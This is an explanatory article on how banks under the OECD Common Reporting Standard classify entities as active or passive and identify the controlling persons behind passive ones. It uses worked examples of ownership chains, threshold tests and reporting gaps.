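# Identifying the people behind passive entities under the Common Reporting Standard, and whether the same can be done for compute

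## Why banks must look behind the entity that holds an account

The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) is a set of international rules under which banks and other financial institutions identify customers who are tax residents of another country and report their accounts. Governments then exchange the reports each year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states, adopted the CRS in July 2014. Keeping money abroad is legal, but the owner normally has to declare the income at home, and the CRS exists because many owners were not declaring it.

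If a resident of France keeps her savings in her own name at a bank in Jersey, the bank reports her and France receives the report. If she instead sets up a company in the British Virgin Islands and the company opens the account, the bank's customer is the company. A report on the company alone would contain its name and a Caribbean address, and nobody would have a reason to send it to France. It would probably not be sent to any government, because the British Virgin Islands sends CRS information to other governments but does not receive any, according to the OECD's review of the territory. France would not learn about the account, even though she still has the use of the money.

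When a passive company holds an account, the CRS requires the bank to disregard the company, find the individual who controls it, and report that person. This is usually called look-through.

### How the information travels

The bank in Jersey reports to Jersey's tax authority, which passes the information to France, where the customer owes tax on the account. France sends Jersey the same kind of information about Jersey residents with French accounts. The OECD's *Standard for Automatic Exchange of Financial Information in Tax Matters* (2018), a handbook for governments and banks, explains that each government has to write the CRS into its own law because the standard does not bind banks directly. The two governments also need a treaty that permits the exchange and an agreement between their tax authorities that puts it into effect. The OECD's model agreement gives the authorities nine months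 after the end of the calendar year to send the data.

Before 2014, a tax authority could get foreign account data only by requesting it, and according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026), it had to justify each request with a suspicion. It therefore had to know already roughly whom it was looking for. Under the CRS, a tax authority receives reports without requesting them, including reports on people it has never heard of. The first exchanges took place in September 2017. By November 2025, the tax authorities of 116 jurisdictions had begun exchanging data, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025), and in 2024 they exchanged data on more than 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion.

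The reports cover interest, dividends, the proceeds of selling securities, and the account balance. The balance is included because the money in the account may itself be income on which the owner never paid tax. The OECD's *Standard for Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information in Tax Matters* (2014) explains that the scope is broad to limit avoidance. If the reports covered only interest, people would move their money into other investments, and if only banks had to report, they would move it to brokers or insurers. If the rules covered only accounts held by individuals, people would hold their accounts through a company or a trust, which is why banks must look through the entity to the people behind it.

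### Origin in FATCA, and the country that stayed out

The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) was modelled most directly on the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), a 2010 US law that requires financial institutions outside the United States to report the accounts of US taxpayers and enforces this with a withholding tax. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom negotiated a model agreement with the United States to implement the law between governments, then announced that they would build a multilateral exchange of tax information on the same basis. The finance ministers of the G20, the group of large economies, endorsed automatic exchange as the expected new standard in April 2013 and the CRS itself in February 2014.

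The drafters deliberately kept the CRS close to FATCA to spare banks the cost of a second, unrelated system. The main differences come from features peculiar to the United States. FATCA covers US citizens wherever they live, whereas the CRS is based on tax residence and has no withholding tax to enforce it.

Achim Pross, the OECD official responsible for information exchange, told Cunningham in *OECD answers your questions about the global automatic exchange standard* that the drafters built on the European Union's Savings Directive and the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), as well as on FATCA. The FATF is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, and its recommendations are the more important source for look-through. Anti-money-laundering law already required banks to identify the individual behind a corporate customer, known as the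 beneficial owner. The CRS adopted that concept under the name "controlling person", so a bank can often identify this person for tax purposes from records it already has.

The United States does not take part in the CRS. The country is listed as an adherent to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Standard for Automatic Exchange* (2014), which contains the legal text, but OECD recommendations are not legally binding and the United States has continued to rely on FATCA. This is a large gap, since Parrinello describes the country as the world's largest financial centre. If the French resident's company banked in Miami instead of Jersey, the bank would have no CRS duty to look behind the company. In 2014 the OECD accepted that the United States need not look through investment entities in countries outside the CRS, citing the withholding tax, FATCA's earlier start, and the expectation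 that most countries would soon join.

The Common Reporting Standard has changed since 2014. On 2 June 2025 the OECD released the current version, a consolidated text that it calls unofficial (Bloomberg Law, *OECD Releases Common Reporting Standard Consolidated Text*, 2025). This version includes amendments that the OECD adopted in August 2022, though the OECD's peer review dates them to 2023. The amendments extend the standard to certain electronic money products, central bank digital currencies and indirect investments in crypto-assets, tighten the checks and reporting, and exempt genuine non-profit organisations. They do not change the basic treatment of entities, which is the part relevant to look-through. Governments apply the amendments once they have put them into domestic law, and in the British Virgin Islands they took effect on 1 January 2026 (KPMG, *British Virgin Islands*, 2025).

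### Whose account it is

Under the CRS, the **account holder** is normally the person or entity that the institution lists as the holder. But if someone holds an account for another person as an agent, nominee, signatory or adviser, the bank must treat that other person as the account holder. If the French resident had asked a cousin in Jersey to open the account for her, she would still be the account holder.

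This correction does not apply to her company, because a company that owns the money in its own right is not a nominee. The company is the account holder and has its own tax residence, so the CRS needs a separate rule about the people who control it. Financial institutions are an exception to the correction. A broker that holds an account at a bank for its clients remains the account holder, because the broker has its own reporting duties.

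A **reportable person** is an individual or entity with a tax residence in a reportable jurisdiction. A jurisdiction is reportable if the bank's own jurisdiction has agreed to send it information and it appears on a published list. Some entities can never be reportable persons: companies whose shares trade regularly on a stock exchange, their affiliates, government bodies, international organisations, central banks, and financial institutions. In the Jersey example, the woman is a reportable person because Jersey sends information to France, but her company is not, because the British Virgin Islands does not receive any.

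An **entity** is any legal person or legal arrangement, so the word covers partnerships, trusts and foundations as well as companies. The CRS divides all entities in two. **Financial institutions** are

- institutions that take deposits, such as banks,
- custodians, which hold securities and other financial assets for others,
- investment entities, and
- insurance companies that sell policies with a cash value or annuities.

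Every other entity is a **non-financial entity** (NFE). This category includes both a shipyard and a company with no staff that owns a block of flats and collects the rent, so the CRS further divides NFEs into active and passive ones. Roughly, an active NFE earns its money by selling goods or services or belongs to one of several low-risk groups, and a passive NFE gets its income mainly from interest, dividends, rent and similar sources.

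### Three outcomes for an entity's account

What the bank in Jersey has to do about the woman in France depends on which of these categories her company belongs to.

If the company is a financial institution, the bank reports neither the company nor its owner. The company must identify and report its own account holders, which for an investment entity include the people who own a stake in it. The OECD handbook explains that financial institutions are left out because they are subject to the same rules themselves. That reasoning holds only where a government enforces the rules, so the bank must treat the company as passive and identify the people behind it if the company is in a country outside the CRS and another financial institution manages its investments. The reasoning also depends on the company reporting honestly, which is hard to rely on when the owner controls it. Critics call the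 resulting gap the shell bank loophole.

If the company is an active NFE, such as a firm that charters yachts and keeps its takings in Jersey, the bank checks only whether the company is itself a reportable person. If so, the bank reports it in its own name; otherwise, as with a company resident in the British Virgin Islands, it makes no report. The bank does not report the owner in either case. The handbook justifies this only indirectly, by saying that passive entities get extra checks because they pose a greater risk of tax evasion. Parrinello adds that an operating business usually has premises, employees and a local presence, which "in theory" make it harder to move and less useful for hiding money. The exemption relies on that correlation, and the owner of a real business can still evade tax on what it earns.

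If the company is a passive NFE, with a portfolio of shares and little else, the bank must identify the individuals who control it, work out where they are tax resident, and report those who are reportable persons. The OECD wanted to limit the use of "interposed legal entities or arrangements" to get around reporting. It extended the duty to entities that pay tax because it was concerned that owners might willingly pay tax on the income to hide the principal. Someone with €2 million of undeclared profits may accept paying tax on a few years' interest to keep the €2 million hidden.

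A bank must look through a passive company to the people who control it even when the company is itself reportable. If a passive company resident in Spain is a reportable person there and has a controlling person in France, the bank has to report the company for Spain and the individual for France. Looking through entities matters because they hold few of the accounts that banks report but, in the countries for which Parrinello gives figures, close to half of the reported money.

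### The bank's decisions in order

For an account in the name of an entity, the work comes down to five decisions.

1. **Who holds the account, and does the bank have to review it?** The bank first sets aside agents and nominees. Governments may let it leave an entity's account alone if the account already existed when the rules came in and holds no more than $250,000. New accounts have no such threshold.
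2. **Is the entity a financial institution, an active NFE or a passive NFE?** For a new account the bank relies on a self-certification, a signed statement by the customer, unless its own files or public information already give it a reasonable basis to treat the entity as active or as a financial institution.
3. **If the entity is passive, who are its controlling persons?** The answer has to be one or more human beings. If another company owns the entity, the bank has to continue up the chain. It may use the information it gathered in its anti-money-laundering checks. Trusts have their own list of people to name.
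4. **Is the entity, or any controlling person, a reportable person?** This turns on tax residence. For the controlling persons of a new customer, the bank may rely on a self-certification from the entity or from the individual.
5. **What does the bank report?** If it has found a reportable controlling person, it sends its tax authority the identity of both the entity and that person, together with the account number, the balance and the income.

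The OECD text orders these steps a little differently. The bank first checks the entity's own residence, then applies the passive test, and it can carry out the parts of the look-through in whatever order suits the case. The result is the same as long as the bank continues after finding that the entity itself is not reportable. If the bank stopped there with the company from the British Virgin Islands, France would receive no information.

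Customers supply much of the evidence for these decisions themselves, so the CRS bars a bank from relying on a self-certification that it knows, or has reason to know, is wrong. If the facts change later, for instance because a trading company sells its business and invests the proceeds, the bank must determine the company's status again.

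## Deciding whether an entity is active, passive or a financial institution

A bank looks for the people behind an entity only if the entity is a passive NFE, so it classifies the entity first.

The bank first checks whether the entity is a financial institution. Deposit-taking banks and life insurers are easy to recognise. A firm that holds securities for other people counts as a custodian if that service and related ones bring in at least 20% of its gross income, normally measured over three years. Private investment companies are harder to classify, because a company that earns mainly from securities can become a financial institution simply by having a bank manage its portfolio.

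For every other entity, the CRS lists eight ways to be active, and an entity that fits none of them is passive.

### The income and asset test

Most trading companies qualify as active by meeting two conditions in the preceding calendar year or accounting period. Less than 50% of the company's gross income must be passive income, such as interest and dividends, and less than 50% of its assets must produce passive income or be held to produce it.

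An entity must meet both conditions to count as active. Some papers join the conditions with "or", but the OECD's legal text reads "is passive income and less than 50 per cent of the assets". The difference matters for a small business with a large portfolio. Suppose a design studio earns €400,000 in fees and €300,000 in dividends on shares worth €10 million. Only 43% of its income is passive, so it meets the income condition. But the shares make up nearly all of its assets, so it fails the asset condition and the bank has to look for its owner. If either condition were enough, the studio would be active and the bank would not have to look.

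The amended commentary in the OECD's *International Standards for Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters*, published in June 2023, lists what generally counts as passive income:

- interest, dividends and annuities,
- rents and royalties, unless they come from an active business that the company's own employees at least partly run,
- net gains on securities and foreign currency, and net income from swaps,
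- payments from cash-value insurance, and
- income from crypto-assets, which the amendments added.

Because of the exception for employees, a letting firm whose staff run a block of flats can be active, while a company with no staff that earns the same rent from its flats is passive. Securities dealers also get an exception for profits from their ordinary trading. Each government may define the items on the list in its own law, but the OECD expects the result to match the list in substance.

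The asset condition depends on the type of asset, not on what it earned that year. Cash counts as a passive asset even in an account that pays no interest, because it could earn interest. A company can therefore become passive just by leaving its profits in the bank.

### The other active categories

An NFE that fails the income and asset test is still active if it belongs to one of these groups:

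- companies whose shares trade regularly on a stock exchange, and their affiliates
- governments, international organisations, central banks, and entities that they wholly own
- holding companies that do almost nothing except own, finance or serve subsidiaries with a non-financial business
- start-ups that are investing in a future non-financial business, for up to 24 months after their formation
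- companies that are liquidating their assets or reorganising to carry on a non-financial business, if they were not financial institutions in the past five years
- treasury companies that lend to and hedge for affiliates in a mainly non-financial group, and for nobody else
- non-profit organisations that meet five conditions

Without the list, a holding company whose only income is dividends from its subsidiaries would be passive under the main test, even if the group's business is making cement. Private equity funds, venture capital funds and similar vehicles cannot use the holding company category, because they buy companies as investments.

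A company is an affiliate of a listed company if the two are linked by ownership of more than 50% of the votes and value, either directly or through a chain of such links. If a listed company owns 51% of a second company, which owns 51% of a third, the third is an affiliate even though the listed company's share in it is only 26%.

The start-up category covers an entity only for the first 24 months after it is formed. *IEIM402183*, a page in the manual of HMRC, the UK tax authority, gives the example of a company that was formed on 1 February 2024 and certified itself as a start-up when it opened its account. By 2 February 2026 the 24 months are over, and the company needs another ground for being active under the CRS.

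### Non-profits with investments

To count as active, a non-profit must exist exclusively for charitable, religious, educational or similar purposes, or be a body such as a trade union or chamber of commerce. It must be exempt from income tax where it is resident and have no owners with a claim on its income or assets. It may give money to private persons only through its charitable work, as reasonable pay, or for purchases at a fair price. If it dissolves, its assets must go to a government or another non-profit.

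These conditions did not help a charity whose endowment was managed by a bank. Such a charity can meet the definition of an investment entity, which makes exceptions for holding companies, start-ups, reorganising companies and treasury companies but not for non-profits. A charity that met it was a financial institution and had to do its own reporting.

The amendments let governments exempt these charities from reporting, but only after a public authority confirms that each one meets all five requirements; self-certification is not enough. The Mauritius Revenue Authority's *The Income Tax (Common Reporting Standard) (Amd) Reg 2026* (2026), which adopts the amended text, does not include these charities in its list of exempt institutions and leaves the income and asset test unchanged.

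### Whose rules apply

Governments write the CRS into their own laws, so the same entity can have a different status in different countries. To decide whether an NFE is active or passive, the bank applies the law of the country where it keeps the account. That country may let the entity use the rules of the country where the entity is resident instead, if the country of residence has also adopted the CRS.

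The law of an entity's country of residence determines whether the entity is a financial institution, if that country has adopted the CRS. A bank in Jersey may therefore need to apply Luxembourg law to decide whether a Luxembourg company is a financial institution, and Jersey law to decide whether the company is active.

### How the bank learns the status

Banks mostly learn an entity's status by asking the customer. The customer completes a self-certification, giving its name, address, tax residence and taxpayer number and ticking a box for its classification. A director, partner, trustee or other authorised person signs the form. The OECD expects the bank to supply the definitions so that customers can classify themselves. The crypto exchange Kraken does this on a help page, *What are the definitions or characteristics of the various CRS classifications?*, which sets out the 50% test.

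HMRC's *IEIM403480* lets the bank use its own records or public information instead of the form. Public information includes official registers, stock exchange disclosures, and the industry codes that chambers of commerce and trade organisations assign. An industry code is weak evidence for this purpose because it describes a company's business, not its assets. A firm coded as a management consultancy may hold most of its assets in shares.

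A bank may not rely on a certification that it has "reason to know" is wrong. It has reason to know if a reasonably prudent person in its position, taking into account what the customer's relationship manager knows, would question the claim. It also has reason to know if the form is incomplete on a relevant point or if something in the bank's files contradicts it. When a service provider reviews the forms for the bank, the bank is responsible for what the provider knows.

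When a customer opens an account, the bank must also apply a **reasonableness test**. It compares the certification with the information it collected then, including documents from its anti-money-laundering checks. The certification passes if the bank finds no reason to know that it is wrong. The OECD does not expect the bank to do its own legal analysis of the relevant tax laws.

The test was written mainly with tax residence in mind. The legal text applies it to the customer's statement of residence, and the OECD's two examples for entities involve an address that does not match and a company that claims residence outside its country of incorporation. Neither example shows a doubtful claim to be active, although the "reason to know" rule does cover such claims. If a self-described consultancy receives only dividends in its account, the bank's own records contradict the claim. But the asset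 condition covers everything the company owns, and a bank normally sees only the accounts it keeps. A consultancy with its fee income at one bank and a large portfolio at another may look like an ordinary business to the first bank.

### When the customer does not answer

If the bank cannot establish that an entity is active or a financial institution, it must presume the entity is passive, so an owner cannot avoid the look-through just by ignoring the form. HMRC's *IEIM403400* has the same rule for accounts that existed before the CRS came in.

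An owner may still benefit from not responding at the next stage. For an older account above $1 million, the bank also needs a certification of the owner's tax residence. If it does not get one, it checks its electronic records for signs of foreign residence. If it finds none, HMRC's guidance lets it take no further action until something changes.

Missing forms also lead to reporting mistakes. In *Common Reporting Standard (CRS)* (2021), a notice on common errors, the Mauritius Revenue Authority told financial institutions to stop reporting accounts as "undocumented" just because a self-certification was missing or incomplete. The label applies only under specific conditions.

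For new accounts, the bank should normally have the certification on the day the account opens. The OECD accepts a delay of up to 90 days in a few situations, for example when a newly created company is waiting for its taxpayer number. Governments can be stricter, and the Isle of Man allows the delay only for insurers, according to KPMG (2026). The OECD also expects governments to have "strong measures" to make sure banks get the certifications. It suggests making a valid certification a condition of opening the account, fining customers or banks, or freezing or closing the account after 90 days.

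### A consultancy that becomes passive

Suppose a woman who lives in France owns a consultancy that is resident in Jersey and banks there. The business is real and its fees are steady, but she leaves most of the profit in the company. The asset figures below are averages for each year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting fees | €600,000 | €600,000 | €600,000 |
| Interest | €2,000 | €6,000 | €10,000 |
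| Passive share of income | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Unpaid invoices and equipment | €400,000 | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Cash | €200,000 | €380,000 | €560,000 |
| Passive share of assets | 33% | 49% | 58% |

The company easily meets the income condition in all three years. It meets the asset condition in 2024, narrowly meets it in 2025, and fails it in 2026. Since the test uses the preceding year's figures, the company is active in 2025 and 2026 and becomes passive in 2027.

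The bank has to act only once it knows, or has reason to know, that the old certification is wrong. It can see €560,000 in the account, but without the company's balance sheet it cannot tell whether that is 58% of the assets or 10%. Suppose the company applies for a loan in March 2027 and submits its 2026 accounts. The bank now has the figures and must determine the status again by the end of the calendar year or within 90 days of the discovery, whichever is later. Its deadline is therefore 31 December 2027. If the accounts had arrived on 1 December, the deadline would be 29 February 2028.

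The bank must obtain further documents or a new certification establishing that the company is active. A new form that only repeats the old claim would contradict the accounts in the bank's files, so the bank could not rely on it. Without better evidence, the bank must treat the company as passive, identify the owner, establish that she is tax resident in France, and report her. France then learns of the account, years after the company began accumulating the money.

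The owner could also keep the company active. If the consultancy had spent €100,000 of its cash on an office for its own use before 2026 began, cash would have averaged 48% of its assets that year and the company would have passed. She could have paid herself a dividend instead. Both can be ordinary business decisions, so it is hard for a bank to tell whether a company made them to stay below 50%.

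### Why entities end up with the wrong label

The customer proposes the classification and often has an interest in the outcome. If the owner has undeclared money in the company, classifying it as active keeps her name out of the reports. The bank also benefits because it avoids collecting her tax residence, filing a report about her and having an awkward conversation with a client. The bank takes on little risk as long as nothing in its files contradicts the form.

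The best-documented case of a customer choosing a convenient label arose under FATCA rather than the CRS, and the label was "financial institution" rather than "active". *Closing the “Shell Bank” Loophole*, by Noked and Marcone, describes how companies belonging to Robert Brockman, a US technology executive accused of concealing $2.7 billion in income, certified to Swiss banks that they were financial institutions, which meant the banks had no duty to report him. Brockman's companies registered with the US tax authority to obtain that status, whereas the CRS doesn't require a company to register with anyone to be an active NFE.

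Defenders of the system could plausibly argue that banks usually ask for proof before they accept that a company is active. Banks already have to understand a corporate customer's business for their anti-money-laundering checks, and many will have its financial statements on file. The CRS also requires governments to make banks keep records of the evidence they relied on, to check banks' compliance, and to have effective penalties. A bank that accepted every ticked "active" box without checking would therefore risk action by its supervisor.

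But the CRS does not require the proof. For a new account, a signed form that nothing contradicts is enough, and even after a change of circumstances the rules allow either documents or a new certification, "as appropriate". So how well the check works depends on each bank's practice and how closely its government inspects it. A bank will catch the consultancy in 2027 if it asks for audited accounts, but may never do so if it asks only for a signature.

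The receiving country is badly placed to find the error, because the bank may not file a report on a company it has wrongly classified as active. Since the amendments, reports have to state whether the bank holds a valid self-certification. This helps a tax authority spot doubtful accounts, but only among those that are reported.

### Active companies that nobody reports

Even when an entity is classified correctly, the owner's country can receive no information about the owner, because the reporting format has no code for an active NFE with a reportable owner. KPMG (2024) lists the three codes that Hong Kong uses for entities: a passive NFE with reportable controlling persons, a passive NFE that is itself reportable, and an active NFE that is itself reportable.

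What happens to the French resident's consultancy, while it is active, depends on where the company is resident:

- If it is resident in Jersey, where it banks, the bank makes no report. The CRS covers foreign tax residents, and for a Jersey bank this company is a domestic customer.
- If it is resident in a territory that does not receive CRS data, the bank again makes no report.
- If it is resident in a country that does receive data, such as Ireland, the bank reports the company for Ireland. The report does not name the owner, and France does not get it.
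- If it is resident in France, the bank reports the company for France, which can look up the owner in its own records.

Like the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands sends data without receiving any, though it applies the CRS in full. The Turks and Caicos Islands has non-reciprocal agreements with the United Kingdom, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, according to the Financial Transactions Information Exchange's *Guidance Notes on the Common Reporting Standards* (2017). An Isle of Man bank whose customer is an active entity from Turks and Caicos therefore has no jurisdiction to report that customer to.

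Tax residence rules narrow the gap a little. If the owner runs her Jersey company from an office in Paris, France may treat the company as resident there too. Under the amended rules, a company with two residences must declare both and can no longer use a tax treaty to choose one. But the bank learns about the second residence from the same self-certification, and the customer has the same reasons to leave it out.

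It is hard to say how much money goes unreported in this way. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) uses leaked data from one Isle of Man bank and finds that, because of how the rules were designed, the bank did not have to review 81% of the wealth held there by residents of participating countries. That figure is not limited to active companies.

The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, proposes in *Isle of Man banking leak* that governments also exchange the names of active entities' beneficial owners. This would close the gap for companies resident where they bank, and entities would gain much less by falsely claiming to be active. Banks should already have the names from their anti-money-laundering checks, but they would have to start establishing the tax residence of the owners of a great many ordinary businesses, most of which have nothing to hide.

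## Naming the controlling persons of a company

Once a bank has classified a company as passive, it has to name the people who control the company. It uses the FATF's test for beneficial owners, because the OECD commentary requires governments and banks to interpret "controlling person" consistently with the February 2012 version of the FATF's Recommendation 10. The FATF defines a beneficial owner as a natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, including anyone who has "ultimate effective control" over a company.

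For a company, the bank works through three steps in order:

1. It looks for anyone who ultimately has a controlling ownership interest, which usually means a stake above a set percentage, such as 25%.
2. If nobody controls the company through ownership, it looks for anyone who controls it by other means, such as a right to appoint most of the directors.
3. If it finds nobody in either step, it names the senior managing official, for example the managing director.

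The 25% figure is only an example. The OECD commentary leaves the percentage to a risk-based approach, so a government or a cautious bank can choose a lower one, though 25% has become the usual threshold.

The bank does not have to look for the people behind the passive company if a company listed on a stock exchange controls it and disclosure rules already make the listed company's ownership transparent.

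### The European Union's version

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) sets out the same test in much more detail. It will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. Until then, banks follow national laws based on an older directive, which treats a holding of "25% plus one share" as a sign of ownership.

The regulation's new threshold is 25% or more. If four people each own exactly a quarter of a company, all four meet this threshold, but none would meet the one in the directive. An ownership interest can also be a right to profits or to what is left when the company closes, so a person with 10% of the votes and 30% of the profits counts as an owner.

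The regulation also changes the order of the steps by requiring banks to look for control by other means "independently of and in parallel to" ownership, even if they have already found an owner. Control by other means always includes the power to appoint or remove most of the board, relevant veto rights, and the power to decide how the company distributes its profits. It can also include voting agreements, family relationships and the use of nominees.

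### Working through a chain

Suppose Alder Ltd, a passive company resident in the British Virgin Islands, has an account at a bank in Luxembourg. Ms Chen owns 40% of Alder and Birch Ltd owns the other 60%. Mr Diaz owns 40% of Birch, and six unrelated investors own 10% each.

Ms Chen is a controlling person because she owns 40% directly. For Mr Diaz, the bank can multiply the stakes along the chain, which gives 40% of 60%, or 24%, just below the threshold. If he also owned 2% of Alder directly, his total would be 26%, above the threshold.

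A bank that just multiplied the shareholdings would name only Ms Chen. But Birch can outvote her on any decision that needs a simple majority, so whoever controls Birch controls Alder. The bank needs to check whether Mr Diaz controls Birch in another way. He might have the right to appoint its directors, or some of the investors might have agreed to vote with him. If so, he is a controlling person of Alder even though his indirect stake is only 24%. If the investors vote independently and he has no special rights, the bank can leave him out under the FATF test.

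The order of the steps makes it easy for a bank to stop after the first. Under the OECD's wording, the bank moves to the second step when nobody controls the company through ownership, and Ms Chen's 40% stake seems to show that she does. The FATF recommendation also requires the second step when the bank doubts that the person with the ownership interest is the real beneficial owner. A 60% block held by others is a good reason for doubt, but it leads to the second step only if the bank notices it.

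The EU regulation appears to make Mr Diaz a beneficial owner of Alder without raising any of these questions. It has a special rule for chains that combine an ownership interest at one level with control at another, under which anyone with an ownership interest in the controlling company is a beneficial owner of the company below. Birch controls Alder because it owns more than half of Alder's shares, and Mr Diaz has an ownership interest in Birch because he owns at least 25% of Birch's. This rule takes priority over the multiplication.

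Suppose Mr Diaz owns 51% of Birch. Multiplication gives him 30.6% of Alder, so he passes the threshold on any method. That figure measures his share of Alder's value but understates his power, because as Birch's majority owner he decides how it votes its whole 60% block. If Birch's stake in Alder fell to 45%, the two measures would give different answers. Multiplication would give 23%, below the threshold, but Mr Diaz would still control a 45% block, the largest in the company.

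Banks in the EU have not agreed on which measure to use. In October 2022 a law firm asked the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, to settle the matter, and described three approaches in use:

- The multiplication test multiplies the stakes and asks whether the result is above 25%.
- The rolling test follows the chain upwards as long as each link is above 25%.
- The dominance test looks for someone who owns more than 50% of a company that itself owns more than 25% of the customer.

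Applied to Mr Diaz, and leaving aside any special rights he may have, they give these results:

| His stake in Birch | Birch's stake in Alder | Multiplication | Rolling | Dominance | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | Not named (24%) | Named | Not named | Named |
| 51% | 60% | Named (30.6%) | Named | Named | Named |
| 51% | 45% | Not named (23%) | Named | Named | Named |

The law firm considered multiplication the riskiest of the three because owners can easily get around it. Someone who owns 60% at each of three levels controls every company in the chain, but the product is only 21.6%. The rolling test can instead include people who have little or no control. Someone who owns 30% at each of three levels meets its threshold, despite holding only 2.7% of the bottom company and possibly having no influence over it.

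Germany uses a form of the dominance test. According to the law firm Deloitte Legal, a person must hold more than 50% at each level, and multiplying stakes from different levels is not allowed. In January 2024 a court in Cologne added that this must be a majority of the votes, not just of the capital. In Germany the bank would therefore leave out Mr Diaz, who holds 40% of Birch, unless he had comparable control by other means. Another law firm, William Fry, says the new EU rules came about partly because countries calculate ownership inconsistently.

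Because the CRS relies on anti-money-laundering checks, this change will affect tax reporting too. When a change in those checks gives a bank new information about a customer, the OECD requires the bank to consider whether the customer's controlling persons have changed. A bank that first identifies Mr Diaz under the 2027 rules must therefore take him into account in its CRS work.

### Five relatives and a director

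Suppose instead that five relatives, all resident in France, each own 20% of Alder, which has €10 million in its account. None of them reaches 25%.

At the second step, the bank asks whether any of them controls the company in another way. The eldest might give instructions that the others follow, or all five might have agreed to vote together. The EU regulation counts a majority of votes held by people "acting in concert", so a voting agreement would make the relatives beneficial owners. A family relationship is only a possible sign of control. If the bank finds no agreement and no dominant person, it moves to the third step and names the managing director.

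The director may be a professional who owns no part of the company. If he lives in Belgium, the bank reports him as a Belgian resident who controls a company with €10 million. If he lives in Luxembourg, where the bank is, it reports nobody. In both cases, France learns nothing about the five French residents who each have €2 million in the company.

The third step makes sense for a company with hundreds of small shareholders, where only the management is in charge. But the bank gets the same result when a family has divided its shares to stay below the threshold. If the first step covers anyone who holds 25% or more, it takes five equal shareholders for all of them to avoid it.

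The FATF does not regard the director as an owner. Its glossary directs banks to record the senior managing official "as holding this position" and states that this does not change the definition of a beneficial owner. The Tax Justice Network's *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022) sought to change this wording. According to Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026), the EU regulation goes further by requiring a bank that finds no owner, or doubts the ones it has found, to record that it identified none and then identify all the senior managing officials.

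The CRS, by contrast, makes the senior managing official the controlling person. An EU bank could therefore record in one file that it found no owner of Alder and in another that the director controls the company. Since the recent amendments, the bank also reports the role that makes someone a controlling person, so Belgium can at least tell that the person named is a manager.

The Tax Justice Network proposed that when no individual qualifies, banks should identify at least the 20 main shareholders or controllers. This would reveal all five relatives. For a company with many small investors, banks would have to trace up to 20 people who have little to do with running it.

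A lower threshold would also help. The EU regulation lets the European Commission set a threshold of 15% or less for types of company with a higher risk of money laundering, after an assessment due by July 2029. The Commission must also report by July 2030 on whether to lower the general threshold. With a 15% threshold, each of the five relatives would count, but seven relatives with equal shares would not, because each would hold only 14.3%.

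The test is poorly suited to tax because the FATF designed it to find out who controls a company, whereas a tax authority wants to know who owes tax. Each relative may owe French tax on a fifth of the company's dividends even if none of them can decide anything alone. Any threshold leaves out some people who owe tax.

### What the bank may rely on

The calculations above assume that the bank knows who owns what. In practice it relies on extracts from company registers, ownership charts, and declarations signed by the customer. Its anti-money-laundering records can supply the names of the controlling persons, but under HMRC's *IEIM403480* only a self-certification can establish whether they are reportable.

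Under the EU regulation, the bank must take "reasonable measures" to verify the beneficial owners' identities, until it is satisfied that it knows who they are and understands how the company is owned and controlled. It must normally do this before taking on the customer. The bank can see from Alder's shareholder list that Birch owns 60%, but to find Mr Diaz it also needs documents about Birch, which is not its customer.

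The bank may leave the work to another regulated firm, such as the one that introduced the customer. The bank must be able to get copies of the documents within five working days, and it is still responsible if the other firm gets the answer wrong.

The chart, the register entry and the declaration may agree only because all three rely on one person's account. The company's adviser may have drawn the chart from information the owner supplied, and the company may have filed the same information with the register before signing the declaration.

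According to the Romanian tax authority ANAF's template, *Controlling Person tax residency self-certification form*, a bank with reason to know that a declaration is wrong should get either a valid new form or a reasonable explanation, with documents where appropriate. But if every document contains the same false information, the bank may have no reason to doubt the declaration.

### When local law falls short

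Some countries' anti-money-laundering laws do not meet the FATF standard. For instance, a country might let its banks stop tracing ownership at the first corporate shareholder, which in Alder's case would be Birch.

The CRS does not allow this for new accounts. A bank may use its anti-money-laundering records only if the procedures behind them are consistent with the FATF's 2012 recommendations. If local law does not require such procedures, the OECD's amended commentary requires the bank to apply "substantially similar procedures" to find the controlling persons. The bank would therefore have to continue past Birch for the CRS, even though the local money-laundering rules did not require it.

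The OECD sets no such minimum for accounts that existed when the CRS took effect. For these, the bank may rely on whatever it collected under its own procedures. If it looked no further than Birch when Alder opened the account years ago, it may not learn the missing names until something prompts a new review.

The rule for new accounts also depends on supervision. An inspector who checks only whether a bank has followed local anti-money-laundering law will find nothing wrong with a file that ends at Birch, so someone has to check the file against the CRS as well.

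### Nominees and long chains

A nominee is a person or company that holds shares, or serves as a director, on someone else's instructions. Suppose Mr Diaz holds his 51% of Birch for a woman in France, under a private contract that requires him to vote as she tells him and pass the dividends on to her. She is the controlling person. The EU regulation lists formal and informal nominee arrangements among the possible means of control, and the FATF's definition covers her too.

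The law is therefore clear enough, but the bank can't see the contract. Mr Diaz has a genuine passport, and his name is on the share register, the chart and the declaration, so the bank can verify his identity and still have the wrong person. Its best chance of discovering this is to notice something that doesn't fit, such as a man with a modest salary who apparently owns half of a company with millions in the bank, or instructions that always come from somebody else.

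Splitting a stake among nominees also defeats the first step. If the woman divides all of a company's shares among five friends, the bank sees five holders with 20% each and goes on to the director.

Long chains cause a different problem, because each extra company adds another set of documents, often from another country and in another language, and the bank needs all of them. If one document is missing or false, the bank can't reliably trace the company to its owner. The owner's percentage also shrinks at every level where someone else has a share, because the percentages are multiplied. Long chains are not illegal in themselves, and large businesses have them for ordinary reasons, so a chain's length is weak evidence that someone is hiding.

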